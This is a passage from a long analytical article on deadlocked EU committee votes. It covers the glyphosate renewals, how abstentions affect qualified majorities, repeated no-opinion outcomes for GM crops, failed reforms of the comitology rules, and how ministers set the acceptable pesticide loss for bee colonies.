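JMPR, the expert panel on pesticides that WHO runs jointly with FAO, agreed with the EU agencies, as did regulators in Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. IARC is also part of WHO, so WHO had bodies on both sides of the dispute. The Commission describes IARC as the only agency that still disagrees. That is a fair count, but many of the agencies worked from overlapping sets of company studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent investigations would be.

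The next assessment ran from 2019 to 2023, and authorities in France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden did the initial work. The companies seeking renewal screened more than 16,000 published studies and judged about 780 relevant. This gave them some influence over what the assessors saw, although a public consultation brought in 300 more studies. EFSA finished in July 2023 and reported no "critical area of concern", its term for a problem serious enough to prevent approval. It also reported gaps in the data, and *No Qualified Majority for glyphosate renewal*, by the campaign group Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe, argued that these should have led to a refusal.

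PAN Europe also pointed to early results from the Global Glyphosate Study, which the Ramazzini Institute in Italy coordinates. They included cases of leukaemia in young rats at doses that regulators had assumed to be safe. The institute's researchers published some of their cancer findings in the journal *Environmental Health* in June 2025. According to the European Commission's *Status of glyphosate in the EU*, the Commission has told ECHA and EFSA to ask for all the raw data and assess whether, together with the other evidence, they change the agencies' conclusions. The Commission promises to amend or withdraw the approval at once if they do, but adds that the study does not by itself call the earlier reviews into question. Waiting for the raw data is reasonable, because with rare tumours a few animals can determine whether an effect looks real, and outsiders can't check that from a summary.

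### From ten years to five

The states first deadlocked in June 2016, when neither the supporters nor the opponents of renewal had a majority. The Commission extended the old approval until six months after it received ECHA's opinion, or until the end of 2017 if that came sooner. ECHA delivered its opinion in June 2017, so the deadline became 15 December 2017. Although the states had not agreed on renewal, they did agree in July 2016 to tighten the existing approval's conditions on how farmers use glyphosate.

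The Commission then proposed approving glyphosate for ten years. Over a million people had signed a petition for a ban, the European Parliament objected in a non-binding vote, and the Commission cut the period to five years to try to win support. On 9 November 2017 the standing committee voted 14 to 9 with 5 abstentions. The nut and dried fruit trade body INC records this result as "no opinion".

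Eighteen days later the Appeal Committee approved the five-year renewal. According to the European Commission's *Summary Report* (2017), three states that had abstained because they wanted a longer approval now accepted five years "in a spirit of compromise". Another state asked for more attention to biodiversity and to amateur gardeners, and the chair rewrote the annexes during the meeting. The supporters represented 65.71% of the population, 0.71 points above the requirement, so any supporting state with a share larger than that margin could have prevented the majority by abstaining.

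The next deadlock was over a one-year extension. The approval was due to end in December 2022, but the new scientific assessment was running late, so the Commission proposed extending the approval to December 2023. The standing committee failed to reach a majority in October, as did the Appeal Committee on 15 November. According to Rana (2022), in *EU glyphosate approval interim extension stalled again*, the Commission was then free to go ahead. It did so on 2 December.

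For the renewal itself the Commission returned to ten years. These are the votes with published counts:

| Vote | Proposed period | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee, 9 November 2017 | 5 years | 14 | 9 | 5 | No opinion |
| Appeal Committee, 27 November 2017 | 5 years | 18 | 9 | 1 | Approved |
| Standing committee, 13 October 2023 | 10 years | 18 | 3 | 6 | No opinion |
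| Appeal Committee, 16 November 2023 | 10 years | 17 | 3 | 7 | No opinion |

Eighteen states voted in favour in both the Appeal Committee of 2017 and the standing committee of October 2023, and only a third as many states voted against in 2023 as in 2017. But the 18 supporters in October 2023 represented only 55.03% of the population, as Germany and France, the two largest states, abstained. (Food Ingredients First's *EU glyphosate reauthorization faces roadblock as key countries abstain from vote* calls the 55.03% a share of member states, but 18 of 27 is 67%.)

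### The arithmetic of abstention

In October 2023 Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against, while Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Malta and the Netherlands abstained. In November Italy switched from voting for to abstaining. L'Indipendente's *Bruxelles si piega alla lobby agricola* (2023) gives the November result as 17 for, 3 against and 7 abstaining.

The population shares for November follow approximately from the October figure. Germany had about 18.6% of the EU's population at the time, France 15.2%, Italy 13.3%, the Netherlands 4.0%, Belgium 2.6%, Bulgaria 1.5% and Malta 0.1%. The three opponents had about 3% between them. If Italy was the only state that changed its vote, the supporters had

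55.0 − 13.3 = 41.7%

of the population, the opponents 3.0%, and the abstainers the remaining 55.3%. There were more than enough states in favour, since the rule requires only 15. The supporters were about 23 percentage points short on population. The table shows what would have happened if some of the abstainers had voted yes:

| Abstainers who vote yes | States for | Population for (estimate) | Result |
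|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual vote) | 17 | 42% | No opinion |
| Italy | 18 | 55% | No opinion |
| Germany | 18 | 60% | No opinion |
| Germany and the Netherlands | 19 | 64% | No opinion |
| Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Bulgaria and Malta | 22 | 63% | No opinion |
| France and Italy | 19 | 70% | Approved |
| Germany and Italy | 19 | 74% | Approved |
| Germany and France | 19 | 75% | Approved |

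In October, a yes from either Germany or France would have been enough to pass the proposal. After Italy withdrew its support, no single state could have secured its passage, and a pair of states could have done so only if both were among the three largest abstainers. Vote changes by five small or medium-sized states counted for less than changes by two large ones.

An abstention therefore works like a vote against when supporters are trying to reach 65%. It doesn't help opponents secure a rejection, which requires 15 states with 65% of the population to vote no. Before the vote, the German news report *Glyphosat* made this point about Cem Özdemir, Germany's Green agriculture minister, who wanted to end the use of glyphosate. He first had to win over the FDP, his coalition partner, and then 14 other governments.

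If Germany and France had both voted against, the opponents would have been five states with about 37% of the population. If all seven abstainers had voted against, there would have been ten opposing states with about 58%, which is still too few states and too small a share of the population. At least five supporters would also have had to change sides before the Appeal Committee could stop the Commission.

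Inf'OGM's *Glyphosate : l’abstention de la France permet son renouvellement* (2023) blames France, along with Germany, for permitting the renewal by abstaining. This is legally wrong, because if both had voted no and no other state had changed its vote, the result would still have been "no opinion" and the Commission could still have adopted its draft. However, two of the large abstaining states could have produced a majority in favour by voting yes, which would have made the renewal a decision of the member states.

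### Was the Commission obliged to renew?

On the day of the vote, the European Commission (2023) said that, "in line with EU legislation", it was "now obliged to adopt a decision before 15 December 2023", when the old approval would expire. It announced the same day that it would renew the approval.

The Commission had a strong case that it could not let the date pass without a decision. But under the regulation on committees, it "may" adopt the draft after a second "no opinion", so the votes did not oblige it to approve anything. It needed the scientific assessment to show that it had to renew the approval, not only make a decision. It argued that EFSA and ECHA had found no reason to refuse, that this was the second full review in a few years to reach that result, and that it therefore had no scientific or legal grounds for a ban. Supporters among the governments relied on the same reviews.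 An answer in the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2023), called the assessment the most detailed that the EU had ever made of a pesticide.

In 2023 the Commission put exactly the same text to both committees, although France wanted seven years and a shorter period had succeeded in 2017. After the second vote, journalists asked about offering a shorter period. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years*, one spokesman replied that an amendment was legally possible but would still need a qualified majority, and another that there was no longer time before 15 December.

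The second answer is correct, but only narrowly. A new draft normally needs 14 days before the standing committee can vote, and the Appeal Committee normally can't meet until 14 days after a referral. Counted from 16 November, those periods would have ended on 14 December, the last day on which the Commission could act. But the chair could have changed the text in the Appeal Committee, as happened in 2017, or the Commission could have amended it after the October vote. Even so, offering seven years might not have been enough. A French yes alone would have brought the supporters to about 57% in November. Votes from both France and Italy would have been enough, but there is no public sign that Italy objected to the length of the approval.

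The Commission defended its choice of ten years as a compromise between the usual 15 and another short renewal. It considered 15 years too long because research on glyphosate was intensifying, but it saw little reason for a short renewal because it expected no new findings soon that would change the outcome. It also noted that it could reopen the approval at any time. It adopted the renewal on 28 November 2023, to run until 15 December 2033.

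On this reading the procedure worked as intended. The assessors gave an answer, most governments agreed with it, very few opposed it, and somebody had to act before the deadline. *EU to reauthorize glyphosate for ten more years* (Food Ingredients First, 2023) reports the applicant companies' statement that 18 of 27 states, with over 55% of the population, voted in favour in October. With only three states against, there was hardly a "predominant position" for the Commission to respect.

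### Why governments abstain

The less flattering reading is that governments abstained because they expected the Commission to decide anyway. Agence Europe wrote that everyone took this for granted. A government that abstained could tell farmers that glyphosate would stay available and tell everyone else that it had not voted for it. Governments that openly supported glyphosate risked losing voters. An Ipsos poll in six EU countries, cited by PAN Europe, found 14% in favour of continued use and 62% in favour of a ban.

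France fits this account fairly well. President Macron had promised in 2017 to ban glyphosate within three years, while the main farmers' union pressed the government to vote for renewal. In a written question recorded by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy called France's abstention a disguised wish to see glyphosate's approval renewed. France and the Netherlands had also helped lead the scientific assessment, but neither then voted on the basis of it.

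The states that abstained had different reasons. France had named the period it preferred, and the German parties could not agree. The three states that abstained in early November 2017 did so because they considered five years too short. According to diplomatic sources quoted by L'Indipendente, Italy had put on record in October that it wanted the text to include an explicit prohibition on use. The vote count does not show whether an abstention came from a split cabinet, an unmet demand or a wish to avoid blame.

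One test would be to take glyphosate off the market whenever the Appeal Committee gave no opinion. An abstention by Germany or France would then have amounted to a ban, and governments that privately wanted the substance could not have abstained without risking its loss. Nobody has tried this with glyphosate. But the Commission evidently saw some merit in the complaint, since in 2017 it had proposed changing the Appeal Committee's voting rules for the sake of what it called "wider political accountability and ownership".

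### Secret positions

Governments can avoid blame more easily when voters can't see how each one voted. The regulation on committees requires a public register that includes the voting results, but the official report on the 2017 appeal vote gives only totals and population shares. It refers to "one Member State" and "three Member States" without naming them. The lists of how countries voted in 2023 come from the press, and the explanation of why Italy changed its position comes from unnamed diplomats.

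In 2021, the environmental law group ClientEarth asked the Commission for the positions and votes of member states on two other pesticides, cypermethrin and mancozeb. The Commission refused, and ClientEarth sued in August 2021. Parallel proceedings delayed the case for years. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, held a hearing in July 2025 and ruled for ClientEarth on 25 March 2026. ClientEarth's *Secrecy in EU pesticide approvals ruled unlawful* (2026) interprets the ruling as confirming that citizens have a right to know how such decisions are made. This is a broad reading by the winning party, since the case concerned two requests for documents. If the Commission starts to publish national positions routinely, governments will at least have to explain their abstentions at home.

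### The litigation

Another General Court ruling concerned the extra year that the Commission had granted in 2022. Aurelia Stiftung, a German foundation that protects bees, had asked the Commission to review that extension, and the Commission had refused. EU law allows an extension only if the assessment is late "for reasons beyond the control of the applicant", the company seeking renewal. The Commission reasoned that the company was not at fault for the delay because it had submitted an admissible application on time and answered every request for more data.

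The General Court held in *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025) that this was not enough. A company can meet every deadline and still cause a delay, for instance by submitting poor data that the authorities have to query. The Commission must therefore examine what the applicant specifically did, and it had not done so "even in brief". The court did not find that Bayer or anyone else had caused the delay. It annulled the refusal to review the extension, which had expired by then, and left the 2023 renewal untouched.

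The ruling matters because repeated extensions can add years to an approval. Glyphosate's first approval began in July 2002 and should have lasted ten years, but extensions kept it in force for almost fifteen and a half. EU law puts time limits on approvals so that the authorities have to review the evidence again, and each extension postpones that review. Companies gain from a delay, so it is sensible that the judges insisted on asking who caused it.

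Opponents have also challenged the ten-year renewal itself. PAN Europe and five partner organisations asked the Commission to review it in January 2024, and Aurelia Stiftung also requested a review. The Commission rejected PAN Europe's request that June, and the groups announced that they would go to court, as Agence Europe's *PAN Europe to lodge an appeal before EU Court of Justice* reported. In March 2026 ClientEarth said that a challenge to the renewal was still pending and that a judgment was expected that year.

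A court can rule against a substance's approval even after its supporters have won the vote. ClientEarth cites a December 2025 judgment in which the EU's highest court found that the renewal of cypermethrin did not rest on a solid and complete risk assessment. But in that case EFSA had warned of high risks to bees and aquatic life, and the states and the Commission had gone ahead anyway. Opponents of glyphosate have a harder task because they have to show that EFSA's own conclusion was inadequate.

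Renewal votes may become rarer. According to ClientEarth, the Commission has proposed letting the EU approve pesticide chemicals for unlimited periods. The Commission had to decide in 2023 because approvals currently end on a fixed date unless somebody acts to extend them. An unlimited approval would remain in force until it was withdrawn.

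## Genetically modified crops: sending deadlock up to ministers

Deadlock is rare for pesticides but normal for genetically modified (GM) crops. In 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the committee that approves pesticides delivered 34 opinions, all in favour of the Commission's drafts. The committee on GM food and feed reached no majority for or against any of its ten drafts. All ten went to the Appeal Committee, which also reached no majority on any of them, and the Commission authorised all ten products.

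Breeders of GM crops alter the plant's DNA directly, usually so that it survives a weedkiller or resists insects. When a company applies to sell such a crop in the EU, EFSA assesses the risks, and the member states vote on the Commission's draft by the same examination procedure as for glyphosate. They vote on whether to allow the product, not on a numerical limit. But more undecided files have gone to a higher body over GM crops than over any other subject, so GM crops are a good test of whether escalation works.

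### From the ministers to the Appeal Committee

Before 2011, a file without a majority in committee went up to the Council, where national ministers meet, but they did not have to decide it. If the Council did not react, the Commission "had no alternative but to adopt" its own draft, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Deadlock among ministers therefore had the same result as approval, without any of them having to formally support the crop.

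The Commission also could not leave an application undecided. It once stopped pursuing an authorisation after a "no opinion" vote, and the applicant, Pioneer Hi-Bred, sued. In 2013 the General Court found that the Commission had failed to act.

The 2011 regulation on committees replaced the ministers with the Appeal Committee and changed the default from "must adopt" to "may adopt". The aim was to raise the debate to a more political level without involving the Council. Under the Appeal Committee's rules of procedure, governments should generally send someone who ranks at least as high as their permanent representative, the country's ambassador to the EU. Under some laws that predate the reform, the Commission must still take a file without a majority to the Council, which can then decide.

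How much freedom the word "may" gives the Commission is disputed. The Commission argues that a company has a right to a decision within a reasonable time, so it cannot leave an application undecided. Mańko (2021), in *Reform of the Comitology Regulation*, a briefing for the European Parliament, points out that the Pioneer judgment on which the Commission relies applied the old rules, under which the Commission had a clear duty to adopt. They can both be right, because the company's right to a decision does not entitle it to approval. But the Commission must give reasons for a refusal, and these are hard to find if EFSA has raised no objection and the states have no common position.

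The Commission cannot safely avoid a decision by delaying it. In 2016 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined 20 delayed GM applications and found that the delays were unjustified and amounted to maladministration. Pascal Durand, a French member of the European Parliament, described the Commission as caught "between the hammer of the Council and the anvil of the big companies".

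### How often the second vote settled anything

Most EU committees agree nearly all the time. In 2015 they delivered 1,726 opinions, of which 36 were "no opinion" and two were negative. The Appeal Committee's record is almost the reverse. Mańko collected the figures up to 2018 from the Commission's annual reports, and the last row comes from the Commission's document on 2024:

| Year | Cases on appeal | Majority for | Majority against | No opinion |
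|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2012 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2013 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2014 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| 2015 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2016 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 2017 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 2018 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2024 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

From 2011 to 2018, 79 of 86 appeals (92%) ended without a majority. For 2011 to 2015, the Commission reports 36 of 40 and the rows above show 41 of 47, but the share is about nine in ten either way.

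The Commission then adopted nearly all of the undecided drafts. Mańko counts 67 of 79, or 85%, but his yearly figures add up to 77, and the total seems to omit the ten from 2016. The true share is therefore probably above 95%. In practice authorisation was the default, although under the regulation the Commission "may" adopt such drafts and does not have to.

It is less clear what the seven exceptions were about. The Commission wrote in 2017 that no draft authorising a GM product had ever received a qualified majority for or against it, and it made no exception for the years when ministers had the last word. Mańko reports that every appeal from 2011 to 2014 concerned GM authorisations, yet his table shows five majorities in those years, so one of the two statements must be too broad. According to the preamble to the Commission's proposal, GM products and pesticides accounted for most appeals,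 not all, which suggests that the five majorities were about something else. The single majority of 2017 was the Appeal Committee's approval of glyphosate for five years.

Escalation also causes a modest delay, for little benefit to governments. On 26 April 2024, the GM committee failed to reach a majority on DP23211 maize. The Appeal Committee also failed to reach one on 29 May, and the Commission authorised the maize on 2 July, 67 days after the first vote. The other nine files took between 67 and 135 days.

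On 26 November 2024, the European Parliament passed resolutions on all seven of the GM products that had gone through both committees that year, after the Commission had already authorised them. Parliament can declare that a measure goes beyond the Commission's powers. The Commission must then review the measure, but may keep it.

### Why the result repeats itself

The Appeal Committee has the same members and the same voting rule as the first committee. In most cases governments have sent staff from their permanent representations, and an ambassador votes as instructed by the capital, as the food safety official did a few weeks earlier. If a government abstained because its agriculture and environment ministers disagreed, sending someone more senior to Brussels does not resolve the disagreement.

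The Appeal Committee fails to settle 92% of its files partly because of selection. It receives only files that have already failed once, about the hardest 1% of the committees' work. Its success rate would therefore be lower than the ordinary committees' even if it were quite good at finding compromises, so comparing the two would be unfair. But a body whose purpose is to settle hard cases should settle more than one in twelve.

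The 2017 glyphosate appeal succeeded after both sides made concessions, so a second vote can work when governments are able to compromise. A government that rejects GM crops on principle is unlikely to accept one because the authorisation is shorter or the conditions are tighter. A government that wants the imported feed but prefers not to say so publicly can leave the decision to the Commission, as with glyphosate.

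### Letting each state decide about its own fields

Governments that permanently disagree can also stop looking for a single answer. Directive (EU) 2015/412 moved in this direction for the growing of GM crops. The EU still decides centrally whether to authorise a crop, but each member state may restrict or prohibit cultivation on its own territory without disputing the safety assessment. A government that opposes a crop therefore no longer needs to win a vote in Brussels to prevent its cultivation at home.

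This also lets governments argue more honestly about the evidence, because those with political objections no longer have to present them as doubts about the toxicology.

The directive covers only cultivation, however, and votes on GM food and feed remained deadlocked. The ten files in the Commission's figures for 2024 all concerned placing products on the market. They included seven kinds of maize or maize combination, a cotton and an oilseed rape. In April 2015 the Commission proposed a second opt-out, which would have let states restrict or prohibit the use of GM food and feed, but it never became law. A national ban on food or feed is harder to fit into a single market than a ban on cultivation, because the products are traded across borders. The first opt-out therefore helped only with cultivation, which each state can restrict within its own territory.

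### The proposal of 2017

After the first deadlock over glyphosate in 2016, the Commission's president told the European Parliament that it was wrong for the Commission to have to decide when the states could not. "So we will change those rules – because that is not democracy," he said. In February 2017 the Commission proposed four amendments, all of them about the Appeal Committee:

1. *Abstentions.* The count would include only states that vote for or against. A majority would need 55% of those states, with 65% of those states' population. More than half of all member states would have to vote for the result to be valid.
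2. *Ministers.* After "no opinion", the chair could call a further meeting at ministerial level. The committee would have three months in total instead of two.
3. *Publication.* The public register would show how each state voted on appeal, not only the totals.
4. *The Council.* After "no opinion", the Commission could ask the Council for a non-binding opinion on the wider implications, and would have to take account of any answer it received within three months.

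The first amendment could change results on its own. Mańko works out the extreme case for a union of 27. If only 14 states vote, eight votes in favour are enough, provided those eight states have 65% of the population of the 14. The current rule requires at least 15 votes in favour.

Take the glyphosate appeal of November 2023, in which seven states abstained. The other twenty are more than the 14 needed for a valid result. The supporters were 17 of 20 states (85%). With the population shares estimated earlier, 41.7% for and 3.0% against, their share of the voters' population was

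41.7 ÷ (41.7 + 3.0) = 93%.

Glyphosate would have passed easily, as a decision of the member states.

This assumes that every government votes as it did before, but the amendment was meant to change how governments vote. Under the proposed rule, abstaining would no longer help to block a majority. If Germany, France and Italy had all voted against, the opponents would have had about 50% of the EU's population and the supporters 42%. The supporters would then have had 45% of the population of the countries that voted, and the result would again have been "no opinion".

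Leaving out abstentions would probably have helped less with GM crops, because more governments vote on each side and the change only removes deadlocks that abstentions cause. In a hypothetical vote on a GM maize, eleven states with 40% of the population are in favour, nine with 30% are against, and seven with 30% abstain. Under the proposed rule, only the 20 states that voted for or against count. The supporters make up exactly 55% of those states (11/20) but only 57% of their population (40/70), which is still too little for a qualified majority.

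### Parliament reverses the default

The European Parliament wanted a deadlocked vote ("no opinion") to mean refusal whenever the underlying law protects the health or safety of humans, animals or plants. Under its December 2020 position, summarised in its *Mechanisms for control by Member States*, the Commission could authorise a product in such cases only if the vote resulted in a positive opinion. Parliament also wanted governments to give case-specific reasons for their votes and abstentions in sensitive areas, and it would have let a simple majority of states, as well as the chair, call a meeting at a higher political level.

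Members voted separately on the new default and passed it by 450 to 224, with 21 abstentions. The other amendments received 633 votes in favour. The amended text then passed by 429 to 85, but 182 members abstained.

Here is the 2023 glyphosate vote under the different rules, with every state voting as it did:

| How abstentions count | What "no opinion" leads to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As now | The Commission may adopt | Renewed by the Commission |
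| Left out (Commission's proposal) | The Commission may adopt | Renewed by the states |
| As now | Refusal (Parliament's rule) | Refused |
| Left out | Refusal (Parliament's rule) | Renewed by the states |

In the third row, the default would have taken the product off the market even though seventeen states wanted it and three did not. The effect would have been larger for GM food and feed, because the states had not produced a majority for a single product. All ten authorisations in the 2024 figures would have been refusals, unless governments that had relied on the Commission to approve products began voting for them themselves. Parliament's legal affairs committee argued that the existing rules left the Commission "no real other choice" but to adopt. Under the committee's own rule, however, EFSA's approval would have done little for companies unless the states could agree.

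### Objections, and the end of the proposal

Governments disliked most of it. By June 2018, according to Mańko, most delegations in the Council opposed the new way of counting, though several were open to alternatives. The French Senate thought it was incompatible with the EU treaties. The Council's lawyers objected to both amendments that would have brought ministers back. They argued that the treaties leave control of the Commission in these matters to the member states individually, so the Council has no role, and that each government may choose whom it sends to a meeting. A "vast majority" of states agreed that the Council should stay out.

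The proposal to publish governments' votes had more support. Many delegations favoured more transparency, but too few backed the amendment. The Czech Chamber of Deputies feared that publication would politicise the committees, and considered the whole reform out of proportion to the small number of deadlocks. Deadlocks were indeed few, but they concerned the files that people cared about. Pötzsch, in *Comitology Reform 2017*, supported publication because voters should know which government is responsible, but rejected the ministerial meeting as a needless delay. The Appeal Committee's record supports him on the meeting, since the same governments would have been voting for a third time under the same majority rule.

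European Law Blog's *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (2025) argues that the Commission wanted to shift blame for unpopular decisions rather than make them more democratic. It proposes instead giving both Parliament and the Council a veto when the states are deadlocked. Verfassungsblog's *No More Blame Game* (2017) had defended the Commission for refusing to take the sole blame for decisions that governments helped to make. The two accounts are largely compatible, since governments do use the procedure to avoid blame and the Commission had good reason to want them to share it.

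Fifteen member states set out their criticism in a joint paper in 2018, and negotiations never produced an agreement. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it was blocked. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), published that October, formally withdrew both this proposal and the proposed opt-out for GM food and feed. The 2011 rules therefore still apply, including their treatment of abstentions. The only change since then has been on secrecy, through the General Court's March 2026 ruling on access to national positions in two pesticide files.

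## Pesticides and bees: a limit the committee would not adopt

Escalation failed with GM crops because the higher body voted on the same question as the lower one. A dispute about how to test pesticides for harm to bees also went up to ministers, but by then officials had changed the question. Officials had argued for years over a 268-page technical manual. In June 2021, ministers only had to decide how far a pesticide may shrink a honey bee colony.

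EU law allows a pesticide on the market only if it has no "unacceptable effects" on the environment, including on insects that farmers do not mean to kill. The law does not define "unacceptable", so somebody has to turn the word into a number before an assessor can apply it. EFSA calls this number a specific protection goal. In its guidance of July 2013, EFSA decided that a colony must not lose more than 7% of its bees at any time because of pesticides, according to *Pesticides and bees*, the notice that announced the guidance.

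### Where the 7% came from

EFSA's experts wanted the loss to be negligible, and they reasoned that beekeepers can notice a loss only when it reaches about 7%. They also considered what researchers knew in 2013 about how many bees die anyway. EFSA's *Review of the Guidance Document for the risk assessment for bees* (2020) calls the figure expert judgement and says that no "sound bio-ecological considerations" support it. Because the 7% mostly reflects what beekeepers can see, a smaller loss might still matter to a colony that is short of food, and a healthy colony might recover from a larger one.

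Data on bumble bees and solitary bees were scarce, so EFSA started from the honey bee figures and applied a safety factor for differences in sensitivity, feeding and breeding.

According to EFSA's *Guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (2013), the scientists agreed the goals "in consultation with" the member states' committee. But the officials consulted about the number were not bound to accept the guidance that contained it.

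### From a colony to a dead forager

Companies cannot easily run a field trial for every use of every product. EFSA therefore proposed to begin with laboratory tests and cautious estimates of exposure, and to ask for tunnel or open-field trials only if the first stage did not rule out a high risk. For that stage, assessors have to convert the limit for a colony into a number of daily deaths, and then into a dose.

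Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A colony has 30,000 adult bees, including 8,000 foragers, the bees that fly out for nectar and pollen. On an ordinary day 800 foragers die. A treated crop nearby flowers for six days. Seven per cent of the colony is 2,100 bees, so if no young bees replace the dead ones, the pesticide may kill

2,100 ÷ 6 = 350

extra foragers a day. Daily deaths may then rise from 800 to 1,150, or about 1.4 times the usual number. Toxicologists look in the laboratory results for the daily dose that kills an extra 350 in 8,000 bees (4.4%). If the foragers are likely to pick up more than this from the crop, the product fails the first stage.

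Estimating how much pesticide bees pick up also requires a choice about how cautious to be. EFSA considered only hives at the edge of a treated field, where exposure is highest. Among those hives it used the 90th percentile, the exposure level that only one in ten exceeds. A lower percentile would let more products pass under the same 7% limit. The member states made no final decision on the percentile in 2013, so EFSA used the one that was common in other environmental assessments.

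### What a field trial can detect

The pesticide industry objected that hardly anything would pass the first stage. According to a statement reposted in Genetic Literacy Project's *European bee policy criticized by industry* (2013), more than 96% of active substances would need further tests, which are slow and expensive. Industry and some governments also argued that field trials could not detect a loss as small as 7%. Together these objections are serious, because a company whose product failed the first stage would then have no practical way to show that it met the limit.

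The complaint about field trials is largely one about sample size. Untreated colonies differ in size, and a trial has to distinguish the effect of the pesticide from these differences. Suppose their standard deviation is 20% of the average colony. For an 80% chance of detecting a real loss at the usual 5% level of significance, the textbook formula gives

colonies per group = 15.7 × (20 ÷ loss in %)².

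Applied to three possible limits, with the invented colony from before:

| Limit on colony loss | Extra forager deaths allowed per day | Treated colonies needed | Untreated colonies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 350 | 128 | 128 |
| 10% | 500 | 63 | 63 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 16 | 16 |

The 20% spread is an assumption, but moving from 7% to 10% halves the number of colonies needed whatever the spread. Real trials are harder because hives beside the same field share its weather and flowers, so they aren't fully independent.

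None of this shows that a loss of 7% is harmless. Governments could have kept the limit and either demanded larger trials or accepted weaker proof. Because the manual contained both the limit and the tests, it was easy to argue against the limit by pointing to the tests.

### Six years without endorsement

Member states must endorse EFSA guidance in the standing committee, the one that voted on glyphosate, before assessors can apply it in ordinary approvals and renewals. They never endorsed the 2013 guidance on bees. EFSA's *Pesticides and bees*, its later page on the review, states that the committee "never endorsed" the guidance "unanimously". Simon Delso's *Bee Guidance Document Saga* (2025), a presentation for the beekeepers' association BeeLife, attributes the failure to opposition from a majority of member states. EFSA's wording leaves open how many states objected, but opposition from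 most of them would have defeated the guidance under any of the usual voting rules.

What happened in October 2018 fits the beekeepers' version better. The Commission proposed to implement the guidance, and the national experts rejected the proposal, according to Niang, in *PAN EUROPE deplores member states' refusal to apply EFSA guidelines*. Earlier that year the states had backed an almost total ban on three neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, after EFSA had assessed them with the same guidance. (Niang writes that 76% of member states supported the ban. No whole number of 28 states makes 76%, so this is probably their share of the population.)

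PAN Europe called it hypocrisy to use a method to help ban three substances and then refuse to apply it to the others. A kinder explanation is that a government voting on three well-studied insecticides knows what its farmers will lose, whereas endorsing the guidance means accepting the results for every later product, including some that its farmers may depend on.

The European Commission (2019) then tried to introduce the guidance in steps. Its draft notice listed some parts for early use, set deadlines for others and described the further work the rest needed. In July 2019, Agence Europe reported, the committee finally agreed by qualified majority to change the "uniform principles", the criteria states use to evaluate pesticides. But PAN Europe complained in EU Reporter's *How agrobusiness and member states join forces* (2019) that the change covered only a very small section of the guidance.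 According to Simon Delso, it left out chronic toxicity (the effect of repeated small doses) and harm to larvae. The European Parliament vetoed the change later that year, arguing that the law required assessors to consider chronic toxicity, and called for the whole guidance to be introduced.

The default was therefore a scheme from 2002, which covered only honey bees and took too little account of repeated exposure and larvae. EFSA had written its 2013 guidance to fill these gaps, and could still use it when the Commission asked for a review of a particular substance. It did so for the neonicotinoids and later for sulfoxaflor. In both cases EFSA found unacceptable risks and the EU restricted use to greenhouses.

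### Four ways to define an acceptable loss

In May 2019 the Commission asked EFSA to revise the guidance. This time EFSA treated the acceptable loss as a question for the risk managers, and in June 2020 it gave them four ways to answer it:

| Approach | Where the limit comes from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term survival | The largest loss after which a simulated colony still survives | Ignores temporary losses of pollination and honey |
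| Natural variation | How far the size of untreated colonies varies by chance | Relies heavily on a computer model |
| A fixed percentage | The risk managers' judgement, as with the 7% | Has no firm biological basis |
| Services to people | The loss of pollination or other benefits that society will accept | Needs a large new research project |

EFSA expected the survival approach to allow larger losses than before. Neither this approach nor the one based on natural variation could cover solitary bees, because no suitable model of their populations existed.

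Fifteen states backed natural variation at a meeting on 30 June 2020, and an informal round in July had a similar result, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *EU environmental groups say proposed pesticide rules would ‘water down’ protection* (2020).

To show what this approach would involve, EFSA ran BEEHAVE, a computer model that follows a honey bee colony through the seasons. In 2015, EFSA had judged the model suitable for setting first-stage limits but unable to predict a pesticide's effects, because it does not include pesticides. EFSA combined three sets of weather data with two descriptions of the available flowers to make six scenarios. It ran 500 three-year simulations of each scenario under identical conditions, so that the colonies in a scenario differed only by chance.

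In the simple scenarios, the smallest colonies were at times up to 40% below the average. In the most complex scenarios, they were up to 80% below it, and some colonies died in the second or third year. The percentage differences were widest in spring, when colonies start to grow, and narrowest around the summer peak. EFSA stressed that these were preliminary runs and not a proposal for the limit. It published fuller documents on the method in December 2020 and March 2021.

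Somebody must decide how much of the variation to use before the model can produce a limit. If the limit is the full range, a pesticide is allowed to shrink colonies by 40% or more. If it is the 5th percentile, the permitted loss is smaller, but one untreated colony in twenty falls below the limit by chance, and an assessor might wrongly blame a pesticide. EFSA planned to ask the risk managers to choose the percentile, so the limit would still have depended on a political judgement, though a less visible one.

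Campaigners had good reason to worry about this. Noa Simon Delso of BeeLife argued that such large uncertainty called for the most protective approach as a precaution. PAN Europe accused member states of trying to bury the guidance (Agence Europe, *PAN Europe denounces Member States’ attempt to bury protective measures for bees*). It is also difficult to justify judging pesticide losses against natural variation, because natural variation makes some colonies smaller than average and others larger, while a pesticide shrinks all the exposed colonies, including those that are already small. A 20% fall in the average is therefore worse for bees than a 20% fall in one hive, even if both lie within the natural range.

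### Ministers choose 10%

The EU's agriculture ministers settled on a maximum loss of 10% in June 2021, far below the full range in EFSA's preliminary runs but looser than the 7% of 2013. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political support by Member States* called 10% significantly stricter than the scheme still in use, and "realistic" because field studies could measure whether a product met it.

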